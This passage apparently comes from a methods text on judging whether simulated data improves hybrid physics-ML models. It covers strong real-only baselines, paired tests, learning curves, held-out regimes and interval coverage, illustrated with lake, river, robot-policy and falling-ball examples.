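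### Comparisons that a hybrid model needs

A corrected success rate doesn't show whether adding simulated data improved a hybrid model or where the simulator's mistakes remain. Finding out takes several comparisons, all on real records not used for training, calibration or choosing settings.

Researchers should train the real-only baseline as carefully as the hybrid, trying the same number of settings for both and penalizing large coefficients in the baseline. Otherwise, the hybrid could predict better merely because it overfits less. Comparison with a strong baseline can also show that the physics adds nothing to the predictions, as comparison with the neural network alone did in the British river studies.

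Testing both models on the same cases makes this comparison much more precise. Suppose the baseline succeeds in 30 of 50 trials and the hybrid in 35. If the trials use different cases for each model, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 9.5 points. If they use the same cases and both models succeed in 28 of them, the standard error is 5.8 points. Simulated trials can reduce it further, but only if the simulator predicts which cases the two models will differ on.

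A comparison made only in the simulator would probably favour the hybrid, because the hybrid learned from that simulator and shares its errors. Hickok's learned policies were trained in the same simulator that overstated their success. Each model's simulated results therefore need their own correction from real tests.

The comparison should also include the simulator alone, both with its standard parameters and after calibration on the same real records. This can show conditions in which the simulator predicts better than the hybrid, as it did near the surface of Lake Mendota. Comparing the hybrid only with other networks would not have shown this.

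A learning curve shows the errors of the hybrid and the baseline for several numbers of real records. It reveals simulator bias that persists as records accumulate. In the lake example with a squared bias of 0.2, pooling is clearly better than real data alone with 20 real records, but worse from 53 on. A study that reported only the result for 20 would lead readers to choose pooling, even though real data alone would predict better after a few dozen more records. Repeating each point with different random subsets of the records shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

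Holding out a whole regime means removing every real record for one range of conditions, such as the hottest years or the largest floods, from the training data and testing only on those records. This can expose parameters that make up for missing physics. A random split can't, because every test record then has close neighbours in the training data. Hickok's benchmark separates the two situations by testing policies on familiar objects, new objects of a familiar kind, and kinds of object absent from training. The last group was one of the main places where the learned policies failed.

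The engineer with the falling ball could have used this test without a 100-metre tower. Fitting g to the drops from 10, 12 and 14 metres gives 8.89 m/s². The simulator then underestimates the fall times from 16, 18 and 20 metres by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 seconds. The errors all have the same sign and grow with height, which points to a missing process that the held-out drops in the original test did not reveal. With a stopwatch error of 0.1 seconds, about 20 repeated drops from 20 metres would show that the largest error is real.

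Even so, holding out one regime tests only one kind of change. A model that extrapolates well from low drops to high ones may still fail with a lighter ball. Researchers should hold out a regime that reflects the change they expect in use, and they can't look at its results until they have finished adjusting the model.

Coverage on real data, meaning how often the model's intervals contain the true value, reveals overconfidence that the model has picked up from the simulator. Simulation-based calibration can't detect this. Measuring coverage takes a fair number of real tests. If 90 percent intervals contain the true value only 80 percent of the time, they will still contain at least 18 of 20 test values about one time in five, so a researcher with 20 tests could easily miss the problem.

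Coverage also has to hold in each regime separately. If rare conditions make up a tenth of the tests, intervals that contain 95 percent of the values in ordinary conditions and only 45 percent in rare ones still have an overall coverage of 90 percent. Dividing 50 real tests among five regimes leaves only 10 in each, and a success rate measured on 10 trials is uncertain by about 30 percentage points. Paired simulations can narrow that uncertainty if the correlation between simulated and real results within the regime is well above 0.35, the threshold for 10 pairs. If the correlation is lower, the only remedy is more real tests in the regime that matters most.
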